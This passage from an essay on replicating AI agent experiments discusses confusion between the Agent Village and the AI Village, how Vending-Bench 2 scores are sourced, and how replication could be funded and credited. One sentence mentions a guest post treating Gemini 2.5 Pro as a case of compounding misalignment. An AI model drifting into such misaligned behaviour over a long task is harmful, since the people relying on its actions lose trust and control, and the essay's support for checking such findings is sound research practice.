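Similar names and repeated numbers can make a finding look better confirmed than it is. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes Agent Village, a four-week project in which 239 agents acted for individual people. That project addresses different questions from the AI Village, whose agents share goals and act for nobody in particular. The research group Epoch AI lists scores for Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulated shop, but takes them from Andon Labs' own leaderboard.

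### Who pays, and who gets credit

Reanalysis already has a little funding. On its *Interactive AI explainers* page, AI Digest advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing the AI Village's data and writing up the findings. It also lists a guest post there about Gemini 2.5 Pro as a case of compounding misalignment. A grant of that size could pay for a few runs at CRUX #1's price but not for a second Village, which would cost about $50,000 a year.

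The organisations with the most money have little reason to spend it on repeating experiments. A company that tests agents gets more attention for opening the first AI-run café than for opening another to check the first one's results. AI Digest runs a single Village because its main aim is to help the public understand what agents can do.

Model providers could contribute cheaply by giving replicators free usage and continued access to old model versions. Because providers have an interest in the results, somebody else should choose which studies to repeat. Charitable funders could set aside a fixed share of each large grant, perhaps a fifth, for another team to try to reproduce the main finding, which would give the original team a reason to document its prompts and scaffold properly.

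Credit for replication is harder to arrange than funding, because a replication that confirms the original result is rarely news. Registered reports would help. The original team can also make the replicator a co-author, which rewards the work but gives both teams a reason to want their results to agree. That problem is smaller if both teams lock their results before exchanging them, as Abrahamsson and colleagues did.
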